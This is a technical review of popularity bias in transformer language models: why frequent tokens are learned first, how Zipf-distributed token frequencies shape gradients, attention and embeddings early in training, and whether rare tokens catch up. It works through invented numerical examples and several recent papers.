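# Popularity bias in transformer language models: why common tokens are learned first and whether rare tokens catch up

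## Token frequencies and the three meanings of a rare-token gap

A language model predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and are trained on text in which a few tokens appear very often and most appear rarely. Popularity bias is a loose name for the effects of this imbalance on a model, which may learn common tokens sooner, give rare ones too little probability, or choose a common token where the context supports a rare one just as well. These effects require different tests, and a model can show any one of them without the others.

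### Tokens and Zipf's law

Before training starts, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. *FR-Spec* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists vocabularies of 32,000 entries for Meta's Llama-2, 128,000 for Llama-3 and 152,000 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Developers often choose vocabulary size by rule of thumb, according to *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law* (2025).

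Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so the tenth word occurs about a tenth as often as the first. The linguist George Kingsley Zipf described the law in the 1930s, though Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, trace it to a 1916 publication by J. B. Estoup. They also found that byte-pair encoding brings token frequencies closer to the law. On a set of film reviews, single characters fit it poorly, but after many merges almost all tokens lay on the predicted line. The fit is worst at the two ends. The top few words occur more often than the law predicts, and words that appear only once or twice make the bottom of the curve uneven.

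*Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) tests Zipf's law on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, tokenized with OpenAI's cl100k_base. Under the law, the 128 most common of the 71,161 distinct tokens should cover about 46% of the text, and they cover 45.7%. The tail is thinner here than the law implies, since tokens beyond roughly the 16,000th rank should cover 13% of the text but cover about 7%.

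*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) counts token frequencies across the whole GPT-2 vocabulary in 10.26 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The 30 most common tokens account for a third of all occurrences, the next 1,215 for another third, and the remaining 49,059, or 97.5% of the vocabulary, for the last third. On average, a token in the top group therefore occurs about 114 million times and a token in the bottom group about 70,000 times.

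Tokens called "rare" in this literature usually do appear in the training data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 50,063 of the 50,277 vocabulary entries occur at least once in the roughly 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia, a family of open research models. Rarity also depends on the text. *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) reports that 12.6% of the Llama-3.1 tokenizer's vocabulary covers 95% of a 100-million-token sample of Wikipedia articles. Zhao and colleagues needed 25% of the Llama-3 vocabulary to cover 95% of a billion tokens from a broader training mixture. Token frequencies should therefore be counted in the model's own training text, or something close to it.

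The tokenizer affects how many tokens are rare. Before tokenization, the English web text in *Tokenization with Split Trees* (2026) contains 58.5 million distinct word-like units, of which the most frequent 700,000 make up 99% of occurrences. Splitting the others into pieces hides much of their rarity, since an obscure surname may consist of common tokens. A larger vocabulary has the opposite effect. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) compared vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 entries and found that the smallest already stored nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words as single tokens, so further entries mostly added rare tokens.

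### From token to gradient

A transformer stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary and looks it up whenever the token occurs in the input. The layers above then use attention to move information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector from each position it can look back to. Softmax exponentiates the resulting scores and divides each by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights that sum to one. A position whose score is 1 higher than another's therefore gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is 3 higher gets about 20 times. A token's attention exposure is the total weight on all its occurrences in the context.

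After the last layer, the model has a single vector, h, for the position. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its output row, and the dot product of h with that row is the token's logit. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target, the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9 nats.

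Training proceeds in steps. Each step takes a batch of text, computes the average loss on it, and works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter. An optimizer then turns gradients into updates. Three ingredients recur throughout the debate:

- **SGD** (stochastic gradient descent) moves each parameter against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. Plain gradient descent does the same with the gradient computed on all the data instead of a random batch.
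- **Adam** keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares (the second-moment estimate), and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the update. A constant, beta2, sets how far back the second average reaches: about 20 steps at 0.95 and about 1,000 at 0.999.
- **Weight decay** shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each step. A parameter that receives no other push drifts towards zero.

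Much of what follows relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's logit. This gradient is p − y, where p is the probability the model gave the token and y is 1 for the target token and 0 for every other token. Training therefore pushes the target's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and every other logit down in proportion to that token's p.

If a token makes up one in 10,000 targets and a model gives it a probability of 0.0001 at every position, then over 10,000 positions its logit gets 9,999 downward pushes of 0.0001 and one upward push of 0.9999. These cancel exactly. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) states more generally that, under SGD, a logit stops drifting on average when the token's average predicted probability equals its frequency in the data. The loss itself therefore doesn't push the average predicted probability of rare tokens below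 their frequency.

The gradient of the output row is the same quantity, p − y, multiplied by h. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits it into "label hits", the positions where the token was the target, and a "softmax background" from all positions, so an output row gets some signal even from text in which its token never appears. By contrast, the gradient of an input embedding is zero for any sequence that lacks the token, as Hayou and Liu (2025) point out in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*. Over large batches, the size of the embedding gradient is proportional to the token's frequency, which is where the early advantage of common tokens begins.

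### Lag, under-prediction and amplification

Learning lag is the extra training time before the loss on a rare token falls. Under-prediction means the model's predicted probability for a token, averaged over many contexts, is below the token's frequency in the data. Amplification means the model favors frequent items more than their frequency and the context warrant.

An invented example shows how the three meanings can differ. Suppose that in every 1,000 positions of some text, 20 follow the words "at the feast they drank". Half of those positions contain "tea" and half contain "mead". Tea also appears in 190 other positions and mead in none, so tea has a frequency of 20% and mead has a frequency of 1%. The figures below describe three models at the end of training.

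| | Loss on "mead" falls at step | "Mead" at the feast | "Tea" at the feast | "Mead" elsewhere | Average for "mead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | – | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Slow model | 40,000 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Low model | 2,000 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Tilted model | 2,000 | 30% | 70% | 0.41% | 1.0% |

In all three models, the loss on "tea" falls at step 2,000. The slow model has only a learning lag, because it learns mead late but ends up with the right probabilities. The low model under-predicts mead but isn't biased towards tea, because the missing 20% at the feast went to other rare drinks. The tilted model passes the average test perfectly, yet it gives tea more than twice the probability of mead in the only context where the evidence supports both equally. Its average is still correct because it gives mead a little probability in contexts where mead never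 occurs.

These effects will often occur together. In a model stopped at step 10,000, slow learning of rare tokens would also appear as under-prediction, and a model that moves probability from rare tokens to common ones shows both under-prediction and amplification. But evidence for one effect is not evidence for another, and treating it as such causes a good deal of confusion.

### Why a higher loss on rare tokens proves little

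The most common proxy for popularity bias is the loss on rare tokens, which is nearly always higher than the loss on common ones. In Kim's smallest-vocabulary model, the average loss was about 4.1 nats on the 2,500 most frequent words and 11.2 on the 20,000 rarest. Part of that difference comes from how the loss is calculated, since Kim adds up the losses of the pieces when the tokenizer splits a word, and rare words have more pieces.

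A larger part of the gap would remain even for a perfect predictor. When the context gives no clue to the next token, the best prediction gives each token a probability equal to its frequency. A token that makes up one in 20 occurrences then has a loss of 3.0 nats when it appears, and one that makes up one in 100,000 has a loss of 11.5. No training could remove that difference without making the predictions worse. A rare token can still have a loss near zero when the context identifies it, as with the final piece of an unusual place name once the earlier pieces have appeared. For many rare tokens, however, the context seldom gives that much information.

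The standard decomposition splits cross-entropy into the entropy of the data and the divergence between the true and predicted distributions. Only the divergence reflects model error. Kim gives this identity for next-token prediction, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses it for word frequencies. The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so the divergence cannot be measured directly. This is one reason Kar trained a small model on an artificial language with known probabilities.

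Averaging the loss only over positions where a rare token was the target can also mislead. A model can lower that average below the perfect predictor's by giving rare tokens too much probability everywhere. At the imaginary feast, a model that gave mead a probability of 60% instead of the ideal 50% would have a lower loss than the perfect predictor whenever mead occurred, but a higher loss whenever tea did.

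### Measuring each gap

The natural measure of learning lag is the loss in each frequency bin, tracked throughout training. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) instead compared two model designs in each of ten frequency bins at a single point in training, after 200 billion tokens. This shows which design has a lower loss on rare tokens, but not when either learned them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual token occurrences as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a given occurrence tends to stay on a plateau, drop fairly quickly, and settle on a lower plateau. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each trajectory and took its centre as the learning time, which does not depend on how low the final plateau lies. On average, more frequent tokens were learned clearly earlier.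 This is good evidence that rare tokens lag in a realistic training run, but it does not establish the cause. Code and tokens that need long context were also learned later, and the comparison by frequency does not control for those factors.

Measuring under-prediction requires comparing averages. Kar divides a token's average predicted probability by its frequency and takes the logarithm, so zero means the two agree and −0.69 means the token gets half the probability it should. The measure is simple and unaffected by the entropy problem. However, a negative value may only mean that training has not finished, as Kar notes, and the tilted model above would score zero.

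Amplification is the hardest of the three to establish, because the test has to vary frequency while keeping the task the same. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) comes close to doing this for prompts. GPT-4o-mini reworded school mathematics problems in more common and less common language, and the study kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.54% of the commonly worded versions and 63.55% of the others. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B also showed gaps of about eight points. However, the rewording instructions asked for "more complex words" in the rare versions, so complexity changed along with frequency. The study also tested how well models handle rare wording, not whether they prefer common answers. A direct test would offer a common and a rare continuation that the context supports equally, and check whether the model gives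 them equal probability.

### Four accounts

Researchers disagree about what happens to common tokens' early lead. *LLM Biases* (2026) emphasizes attention, where softmax can turn a modest early advantage in a token's representation into a disproportionate share of exposure. A rival account attributes the lag more to the optimizer than to the transformer, because rare tokens fall much further behind under plain gradient descent than under Adam. But according to Kar, adaptive optimizers such as Adam can themselves keep rare tokens below their true frequency, and weight decay may have a similar effect. The simplest explanation is that rare tokens have few examples and compete for limited model capacity, in which case any learner would show much of the same gap on the same data. These accounts differ on whether the gap closes with longer training, whether it changes when only the optimizer changes,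 how much additional examples or a larger model would shrink it, and whether any gap then remains that frequency and context do not justify.

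## Why frequent tokens change first in training

The four accounts agree about how training starts but disagree about what happens later. During the first steps, the gradients are much larger for the parameters of common tokens than for those of rare ones. A short calculation shows why for the simplest kind of parameter, and several recent papers extend the calculation to larger parts of a transformer.

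### The first update

Suppose a model has an output bias for each token, an adjustable number that it adds to the token's logit in every context. Many transformers have no such biases, but including them makes the arithmetic simple. If all logits start at zero, softmax gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary a probability of 1/V.

The bias has the same gradient as the logit, p − y. At the start, p is 1/V at every position, and the average of y is q, the token's frequency. Under gradient descent, the expected first update to the bias is therefore:

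learning rate × (q − 1/V)

With a vocabulary of 50,000, 1/V is 0.00002. In one step, the bias of a token with a frequency of 0.05 therefore rises by 0.04998 times the learning rate, while the bias of a token with a frequency of 0.000001 falls by 0.000019 times the learning rate. The common token's bias moves about 2,600 times as far. If both kept up this pace at a learning rate of 1, the common token's bias would move by 1 in about 20 steps, and the rare token's in about 53,000.

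Both pushes correct the model's initial uniform predictions, which give the common token 1/2,500 of the probability it should have and the rare token 20 times too much. So the model begins by over-predicting rare tokens on average. Common tokens have an early advantage in learning speed, which by itself makes rare tokens lag but doesn't make the model under-predict them.

The first update also barely separates rare tokens from one another. It can't push any token down by more than 0.00002 units, so a one-in-a-million token and a one-in-ten-million token get almost the same push, although the first should end up with ten times the probability of the second. If frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, roughly the 4,400 most common tokens would go up and the other 45,600 would go down.

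In a model without output biases, the output rows can have much the same effect. The gradient for each row is (p − y)h. If the h vectors from different contexts share a component, moving a token's row along that component raises the token's logit in every context, as a bias would.

### Frequency in pairs of tokens

A language model also has to learn which tokens go together. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for a transformer's weight matrices after the first few steps of plain gradient descent. Their model has several attention layers, each of which adds its result to its input, as in ordinary transformers. It has no trainable embeddings and no feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each token enters as a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token itself and 0 for all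 the others. Every weight matrix therefore has one row and one column per token, and each entry shows how strongly the model links two tokens.

Each layer has a query-key matrix, which sets the attention scores, and a value matrix, which determines what attention passes on from each position. A single output matrix turns the last layer's result into logits.

The derivation assumes that all weights start as random numbers very close to zero. It also assumes that the number of training steps times the learning rate is at most the smaller of 1/(12L) and 5/(8√T), where L is the number of layers and T is the length of the training sequences. Within that limit, the predictions stay close to uniform, and the leading term, which is the largest part of each matrix's accumulated updates, approximates the whole matrix.

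For the output matrix, the leading term after s steps at learning rate η is s × η × B. The entry of B for the current token i and the next token j is:

B(i, j) = P(i) × (P(j | i) − 1/V)

P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is the share of i's occurrences that are followed by j. This repeats the bias calculation separately for each current token. Adding up the entries for j over all current tokens gives q − 1/V, as before.

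Every entry in row i contains the factor P(i), the frequency of token i, and in the first training steps this factor can matter more than how reliable a pairing is. If a token has a frequency of 0.01 and its most common successor follows it 5% of the time, the entry for that pair is about 0.0005. If a token has a frequency of 0.00001 and always has the same successor, the entry is only 0.00001, so the weight for that pair grows 50 times more slowly.

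Frequency enters twice when the model compares tokens with each other. The attention formulas use a measure of how interchangeable two tokens are, based on which tokens come before them. Leaving out small centering terms, the measure is:

similarity of i and j = P(i) × P(j) × overlap

The overlap is large when the same tokens tend to precede both i and j. In children's stories, for example, Im and colleagues found strong links between "happy" and words such as "sad", "excited" and "scared". The frequency factor is 0.0001 for two tokens that each have a frequency of 0.01, and 0.0000000001 for two tokens that each have a frequency of 0.00001. With equal overlap, the common pair has a million times the weight of the rare pair.

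A pair with one common and one rare token falls in between. Again assuming equal overlap, the rare token's link to the common one has a thousand times the weight of its link to another rare token. A rare word will therefore tend to form its strongest early associations with common words, even when a rare synonym fits much better.

The third statistic in the formulas measures how often one token appears anywhere before another in the text. For instance, it links "fish" to "pond" and "lake". This too is a joint probability, so its entries are small whenever either token is rare.

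### Why attention weights form later

The matrices do not start growing together. If all weights are exactly zero at the start, the leading terms have these coefficients:

| After step | Output matrix | Value matrices | Query-key matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2η | η² | 0 |
| 3 | 3η | 3η² | 2η⁴ |
| 5 | 5η | 10η² | 35η⁴ |

At a learning rate of 0.005, the coefficients after five steps are 0.025 for the output matrix, 0.00025 for the value matrices and about 0.00000002 for the query-key matrices. Each coefficient multiplies a different pattern, so these are not the sizes of the weights, but the output matrix clearly comes first and the query-key matrices last.

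The delay comes from the chain rule. Attention can only affect the loss through the value and output matrices. While the output matrix is zero, changing the value matrices doesn't alter the predictions, so their gradient is zero. The output matrix changes at step 1, which gives the value matrices a gradient at step 2. The query-key matrices get a gradient only once both the output and value matrices are nonzero, so they first change at step 3. Small random starting weights lead to the same leading terms. Ordinary transformers start from larger weights, which give every matrix some gradient from the first step, so the order should be less strict.

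Until the query-key matrices grow, attention is almost uniform over the context, so a token that makes up 5% of the context gets about 5% of the attention. Common tokens already get most of the attention, but only because they occur most often.

Frequency also affects the query-key matrices once they start to grow, because their leading term combines all three statistics and averages over every place where two tokens occur together. But the formula subtracts the average score over the preceding tokens, so a high frequency makes an entry large but doesn't determine its sign. The sign depends on whether the earlier token helps predict the next token better than the preceding tokens do on average.

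Attention contributed little at this stage. In an ablation, Im and colleagues removed the leading term from one matrix at a time in a trained three-layer model with a loss of 5.349 nats. Removing it from a query-key matrix raised the loss to at most 5.361, while removing it from a value matrix raised the loss to between 6.19 and 6.53. Removing it from the output matrix raised the loss to 8.29, which is worse than uniform guessing.

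### How closely trained weights matched the formulas

The three-layer model learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. Im and colleagues compared its weights with the leading terms by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices differ only in scale and 0 when their patterns have nothing in common. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity stayed above 0.998 for every matrix during 100 passes through the data. A shorter run with a byte-pair vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gave almost the same result. At a learning rate of 0.05, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

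These runs lasted far longer than the proof covers. At the lower learning rate, the proof covers about five steps, while 100 passes take about 3,200. At the higher rate, it does not cover even one step. Even within the five steps, the proof allows an error in the query-key matrices about a thousand times larger than the coefficient of their leading term. The support for the attention formula therefore comes from the measured match rather than the proof.

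The match also covers only a weak model. The loss in the faster run fell from 8.00 nats, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, which is equivalent to uniform guessing among about 210 words. A similarity of 0.7 means the leading term accounts for about half of the squared size of the weights, so by then the model had learned a good deal that the formulas leave out.

None of this directly tests rare tokens. A single similarity score for a whole matrix depends mostly on its largest rows. A row a thousand times smaller contributes about a millionth as much, so the rows for rare tokens could be badly wrong without visibly changing the score. The experiment also left out every story with a word outside the 3,000 most common, which removed most of the rare words.

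Im and colleagues also studied Pythia-1.4B, an open model with feed-forward layers and trainable embeddings. They computed the leading terms from 100,000 web texts and compared them with the associations in each layer at successive checkpoints. Early in training the agreement was very strong, except for attention in the first layer. It then weakened gradually, starting in the earlier layers. This is good evidence that real models begin with simple co-occurrence patterns. But the comparison rescaled every row of the leading terms to the same length, which removes the factor P(i), so it supports the predicted pattern of associations but does not test the predicted head start for common tokens.

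### What the first steps write into embeddings

Real transformers have trainable embeddings, and there the effect of frequency depends on what the model is learning to predict. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, studied a one-layer attention model that sorts texts into two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The model has a fixed output vector v, and training changes only the embeddings. After one step of gradient descent, the change in a token's embedding is approximately:

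(step size / 2) × α × v

α is the number of times the token occurs in positive texts minus the number of times it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. This differs from the token's frequency. A word that makes up 5% of all text but occurs equally often in both classes has an α of zero, so the formula predicts no change for it.

Frequency still multiplies any imbalance. Suppose "awful" makes up 0.01% of the text and 90% of its occurrences are in negative reviews. Its α is −0.00008. If "the" makes up 5% of the text and 50.1% of its occurrences happen to be in positive reviews, its α is 0.0001. The first step would then change the embedding of "the" more than that of "awful", although "the" is almost useless for the task.

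The proof requires extremely wide embeddings. With 4,096 dimensions, the error it allows is larger than any possible value of the main term. However, in experiments on IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews, Wu and colleagues found a similar structure in a two-layer model trained to convergence. Tokens more strongly associated with one class overlapped more with the output vector and got higher attention scores.

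A similar cancellation occurs in next-token prediction. At the start of training, the update to the output matrix depends on how each token's successors differ from a uniform distribution, and almost every token's do. Once the model has learned the overall token frequencies, the update depends on how the successors differ from those frequencies. The update for token i is then proportional to P(i) × (P(j | i) − q), where q is the frequency of j. A common token therefore stops having any effect if its successors match the overall frequencies, but it keeps its advantage if they are distinctive.

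In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) derived how the gradient of a token's embedding depends on the token's frequency in a broader class of prediction tasks. They began with a simple network that sums the embeddings of all input tokens and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The part of the gradient that comes from the correct answers contains the factor r, the share of input positions that the token occupies. All else equal, the embedding of a token that occurs a thousandth as often moves a thousandth as fast.

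The rest of the gradient is a sum of terms. The simplest depends only on which answers occur with the token, and each later term adds one more input token from the context. Each extra token multiplies the term by another embedding, and the embeddings are tiny under small initialization. With 1,000 dimensions and starting values around 0.001, each extra token makes a term roughly a thousand times smaller, ignoring constants. As the embeddings grow, this suppression disappears and context begins to matter.

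Yao and colleagues observed this order in small arithmetic tasks. When a network learned to add two numbers, the embeddings first formed a smooth line in numerical order, which matches the sums that each number tends to produce. Odd and even numbers separated later. In modular addition, where the sum wraps around at a fixed number, every input number produces every answer equally often, so the simplest term carries no useful information. All the embeddings first pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network made little progress until the context terms grew.

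The tasks support the order of learning, but they did not compare common tokens with rare ones, so the frequency factor rests on the derivation. Together, the order and the frequency factor imply that delays can compound for a rare token that only context can identify, because its r is small in every term and the terms it needs are the last to grow.

With attention, the gradient that reaches a token's embedding through the keys and values still contains the factor r, multiplied by the attention weight on the token. A token that receives more attention gets larger updates to its embedding. Attention could therefore enlarge the early advantage of common tokens if it comes to favour them.

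### Attention moves towards the most common token, then away

In one simple setting, it does favour them for a while. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer with trainable embeddings on artificial sequences. At each position, the sequence either repeats the current token or draws a new one according to fixed frequencies. One token is common, and the others are rare and almost equally frequent. As in the other derivations, all weights start close to zero. Training then passes through four stages.

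1. **Condensation.** The embeddings grow along a single shared direction, and each token's embedding has a length proportional to its frequency. The output weights take on the familiar pattern of frequency minus 1/V. The attention weights hardly change, because their gradient is zero when all weights are zero. At the end of this stage, the model predicts the overall frequencies whatever the context.
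2. **Focus.** The attention weights now grow exponentially. The score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so every token attends more and more to the most common one.
3. **Dilution.** The growth of attention feeds back into the embeddings. The embedding of the common token and those of the rare tokens move in opposite directions, and the rare ones shrink. This lowers their attention scores for the common token, and the focus fades.
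4. **New directions.** Small differences in frequency among the rare tokens allow their embeddings to leave the shared direction, so the model can begin to tell them apart.

The product of frequencies in the second stage also appears in Im and colleagues' similarity measure, although the two models differ in most other respects. But in this model, the product has a definite sign and shifts attention towards the common token.

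Chen and colleagues tested the stages with four tokens that had frequencies of 75%, 19%, 5% and 1%. Between steps 350 and 550, every position attended more to the most common token. Afterwards, that token attended mainly to itself, and the others attended to it less. The cycle then repeated with the second most common token, while the embeddings of the remaining two shrank and grew back. The tokens in this model went through the cycle in order of frequency.

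The same one-layer model showed similar swings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories. In one short WikiText sequence, attention from the word "continue" moved to whitespace, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. This evidence from real text is fairly thin because it comes from a handful of tokens. The model is also simple, with only one attention layer and no normalization, a standard component that rescales the vectors between layers. Still, the result shows that an early focus on common tokens need not last, since the same training process that created the focus later removed it.

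### Untrained models are not neutral

All these derivations start from weights close to zero, and most start from nearly uniform predictions. But Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that a real transformer's random starting weights already favour some tokens. They fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens into an untrained GPT-2-style model and recorded which token it ranked first each time. The most common top-ranked token came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random draw.

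The effect varied widely between models. In a version with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for 10.2% of random inputs. In a small model with the Llama-2 design, no token ranked first for as much as 0.1% of inputs, although even that rate would be well above chance. The token that ranked first most often also changed with the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights, so it did not depend on token frequency in any text.

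Li and colleagues traced the preference to the feed-forward layers. Their activation functions treat positive and negative inputs differently, which pushes the vectors from unrelated inputs towards a common direction. The token whose output row lies closest to that direction then tends to get the highest probability. Attention strengthens the effect by averaging over positions but does not create it. A model with only attention layers showed no clear preference for any token. Assuming a neutral start is therefore reasonable for the attention-only model of Im and colleagues, but less so for a full transformer.

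This complicates the first-step calculation but doesn't invalidate it. The experiment counted how often a token came first, and a token can come first with a probability only slightly above 1/V. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the favourite starts with a logit 1 higher than all the others. Its probability is then about 0.000054 instead of 0.00002. If its frequency is 0.05, its first upward push falls only from 0.04998 to 0.04995 units. If its frequency is 0.000001, its first downward push almost triples, from 0.000019 to 0.000053 units.

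The tokens that an untrained model happens to favour are usually rare, because most of the vocabulary is rare. Training begins by lowering their excess probability. These starting preferences add noise to how individual rare tokens change early in training, but they cannot explain a systematic preference for common ones. Training does not fully erase these preferences. Li and colleagues found that after a pass through about 10 billion tokens of web text, a model's final-layer outputs still correlated weakly with those of its untrained version.

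The shared direction also gives the vectors from different contexts a common component, which lets output rows act like output biases. In the untrained GPT-2-style model, final vectors from unrelated inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. The bias calculation may therefore describe the first training steps of such a transformer better than its simplicity suggests.

### Beyond the first steps

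In a model with only output biases, the early advantage of common tokens always disappears with a suitable learning rate. The gradient for a common token shrinks as its predicted probability approaches its frequency, while rare tokens continue to adjust. The loss has no false minimum where training could get stuck, so gradient descent eventually matches every token's predicted probability to its frequency, although rare tokens take much longer. This is not guaranteed for a transformer, where embeddings, attention and output weights all affect one another's gradients.

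The formulas of Im and colleagues no longer apply once the model has learned the common tokens, because they depend on predictions that are still close to uniform. Chen and colleagues followed training further, but in a much simpler model. How long rare tokens take to learn over a full training run has to be measured.

The derivations also assume plain gradient descent, or its limit with infinitely small steps, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a related optimizer. Adam divides each update by the size of past gradients. On the first step, this almost completely cancels the size of the current gradient, so every parameter whose gradient isn't close to zero moves by about one learning rate. The common token's bias rises by that amount and the rare token's falls by the same amount, although their gradients differ by a factor of 2,600. The exception is the input embeddings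 of tokens absent from the batch, which still get no gradient from the data.

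## The case that attention amplifies the early advantage and training preserves it

In *LLM Biases*, Jinhui Han, Ming Hu and Xilin Zhang argue that the early lead of common tokens could become permanent if attention amplified it before rare tokens had time to catch up. Their mathematics concerns recommender systems, but they extend the conclusion to language models, whose output they think may gradually become more uniform for the same reason.

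The recommenders in the study are transformers that generate items much as a language model generates words. Each film, song or product has a code made of one or more tokens. A user's history is the sequence of codes for everything the user has clicked, watched or bought, and the model predicts the next code token by token. The analysis examines how a single attention head, one of several that run in parallel in a layer, processes this history.

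### How a small lead could grow

Suppose token h fills a share p_h of the positions in the history. Han and colleagues assume that all occurrences of a token share one key vector, so they all get the same attention score, s_h. The token's attention exposure is then:

exposure of h = p_h × exp(s_h) / (sum of p_g × exp(s_g) over all tokens g)

The denominator cancels when comparing two tokens:

exposure of h / exposure of g = (p_h / p_g) × exp(s_h − s_g)

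If attention scores are equal, tokens receive attention in proportion to their frequency. Common tokens can therefore get more than their share only if training gives them higher scores.

To show why it might, Han and colleagues replace the usual training loss with a simpler surrogate, minus the logarithm of the target's exposure. This loss falls when the head puts more attention on earlier occurrences of the token that comes next. Its gradient has the same form as the gradient of a logit, with exposure in place of predicted probability:

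gradient for the key of h = (exposure of h − y) × query / √d

As before, y is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise, and d is the number of dimensions. Each training step moves the target's key towards the current query and moves every other key away from it in proportion to that token's exposure.

The expected update follows from averaging over training examples. Token h is the target in a share p_h of them. Let w_h be the average query when h is the target, and w̄ the average query overall. The pull towards queries then averages p_h × w_h. While all scores are still nearly equal, the exposure of h is close to p_h, so the push away from queries averages about p_h × w̄. At learning rate η, this gives:

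expected change in the key of h ≈ (η / √d) × p_h × (w_h − w̄)

The key moves towards the queries that typically come before h, at a speed proportional to the token's frequency. This is the attention version of the early advantage. It differs from the output-bias calculation because exposure already equals frequency at the start. If queries contained no information about the target, w_h would equal w̄ for every token, and no key would move on average. Frequency therefore determines how quickly each key learns from context, but doesn't create a lead by itself.

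### The amplification ratio

Han and colleagues define the amplification ratio as the expected exposure ratio of two tokens divided by their frequency ratio. A value of 1 means that attention follows frequency, and a higher value means that the first token gets more than its share. Their Proposition 2 puts a lower bound on this ratio under four assumptions:

1. The queries have bounded length.
2. The training examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, in which h is the target with probability p_h.
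3. All keys are equal at the start of training.
4. Later training does not fully offset the early advantage before training stops.

After N training steps, the bound is:

amplification ratio ≥ exp[(ηN / d) × (p_h × a_h − p_g × a_g) − residual]

The alignment a_h is the dot product of the current query with w_h − w̄, so it measures how well the query fits token h. The residual limits how much later updates can change the result.

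In an invented example, two tokens have frequencies of 0.10 and 0.01, and the query fits both equally well. If the product of ηN/d and their shared alignment is 20, and we ignore the residual, the exponent is 20 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 1.8, and exp(1.8) is about 6. The common token's exposure therefore grows from 10 times the rare token's to about 60 times.

The bias in this model comes from unequal learning speeds and the exponential in softmax, both of which exist in real transformers, rather than from any rule that promotes popular items. In a recommender, the bias could also reinforce itself, since users click on what they see and the platform trains the next model on those clicks. Han and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individual users, whose most frequent interests could crowd out the rest.

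However, the result depends heavily on the query fitting both tokens about equally well. Because w̄ is the frequency-weighted average of all the w_h, the alignments sum to zero under the same weights, so a query that fits some tokens better than average must fit others worse. For two tokens that it fits equally badly, the common token's score falls faster, and the formula favours the rare one. With a factor of −20 in the example, the typical exposure ratio would shrink from 10 to about 1.7. The head therefore learns sooner for common tokens than for rare ones when a token is relevant and when it is not, but the early updates don't favour common tokens for every query.

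### Frequency sets the speed but not the destination

The update above leaves out what happens once the scores begin to differ. A token whose score has risen gets more exposure, which strengthens the push away from queries. The appendix of *LLM Biases* includes this correction:

expected change in the key of h ≈ (η p_h / √d) × (w_h − w̄) − (η p_h / d) × C × δ_h

δ_h is the difference between the key of h and the average key, and C is a matrix that describes the typical size and direction of queries. The correction also contains p_h. The key stops moving on average when the two terms are equal:

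(η p_h / √d) × (w_h − w̄) = (η p_h / d) × C × δ_h

Dividing both sides by η p_h / √d leaves:

w_h − w̄ = C × δ_h / √d

The token's own frequency has cancelled. A rare token approaches its final position more slowly than a common one, but that position depends only on how its typical queries differ from the average. (The average does depend on the frequencies, but it is the same for every token.)

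In the invented example, suppose the scores of both tokens would eventually rise by 2, and each approaches that level at a speed proportional to the token's frequency. The table compares the exposure ratio from the uncorrected formula with the ratio from a simplified corrected version, which holds the average key fixed. Time 1 is when the uncorrected ratio reaches 60.

| Training time | Exposure ratio without correction | Exposure ratio with correction |
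|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 60 | 29 |
| 2.5 | 900 | 40 |
| 10 | about 660 million | 21 |
| 50 | about 10^40 | 10.1 |

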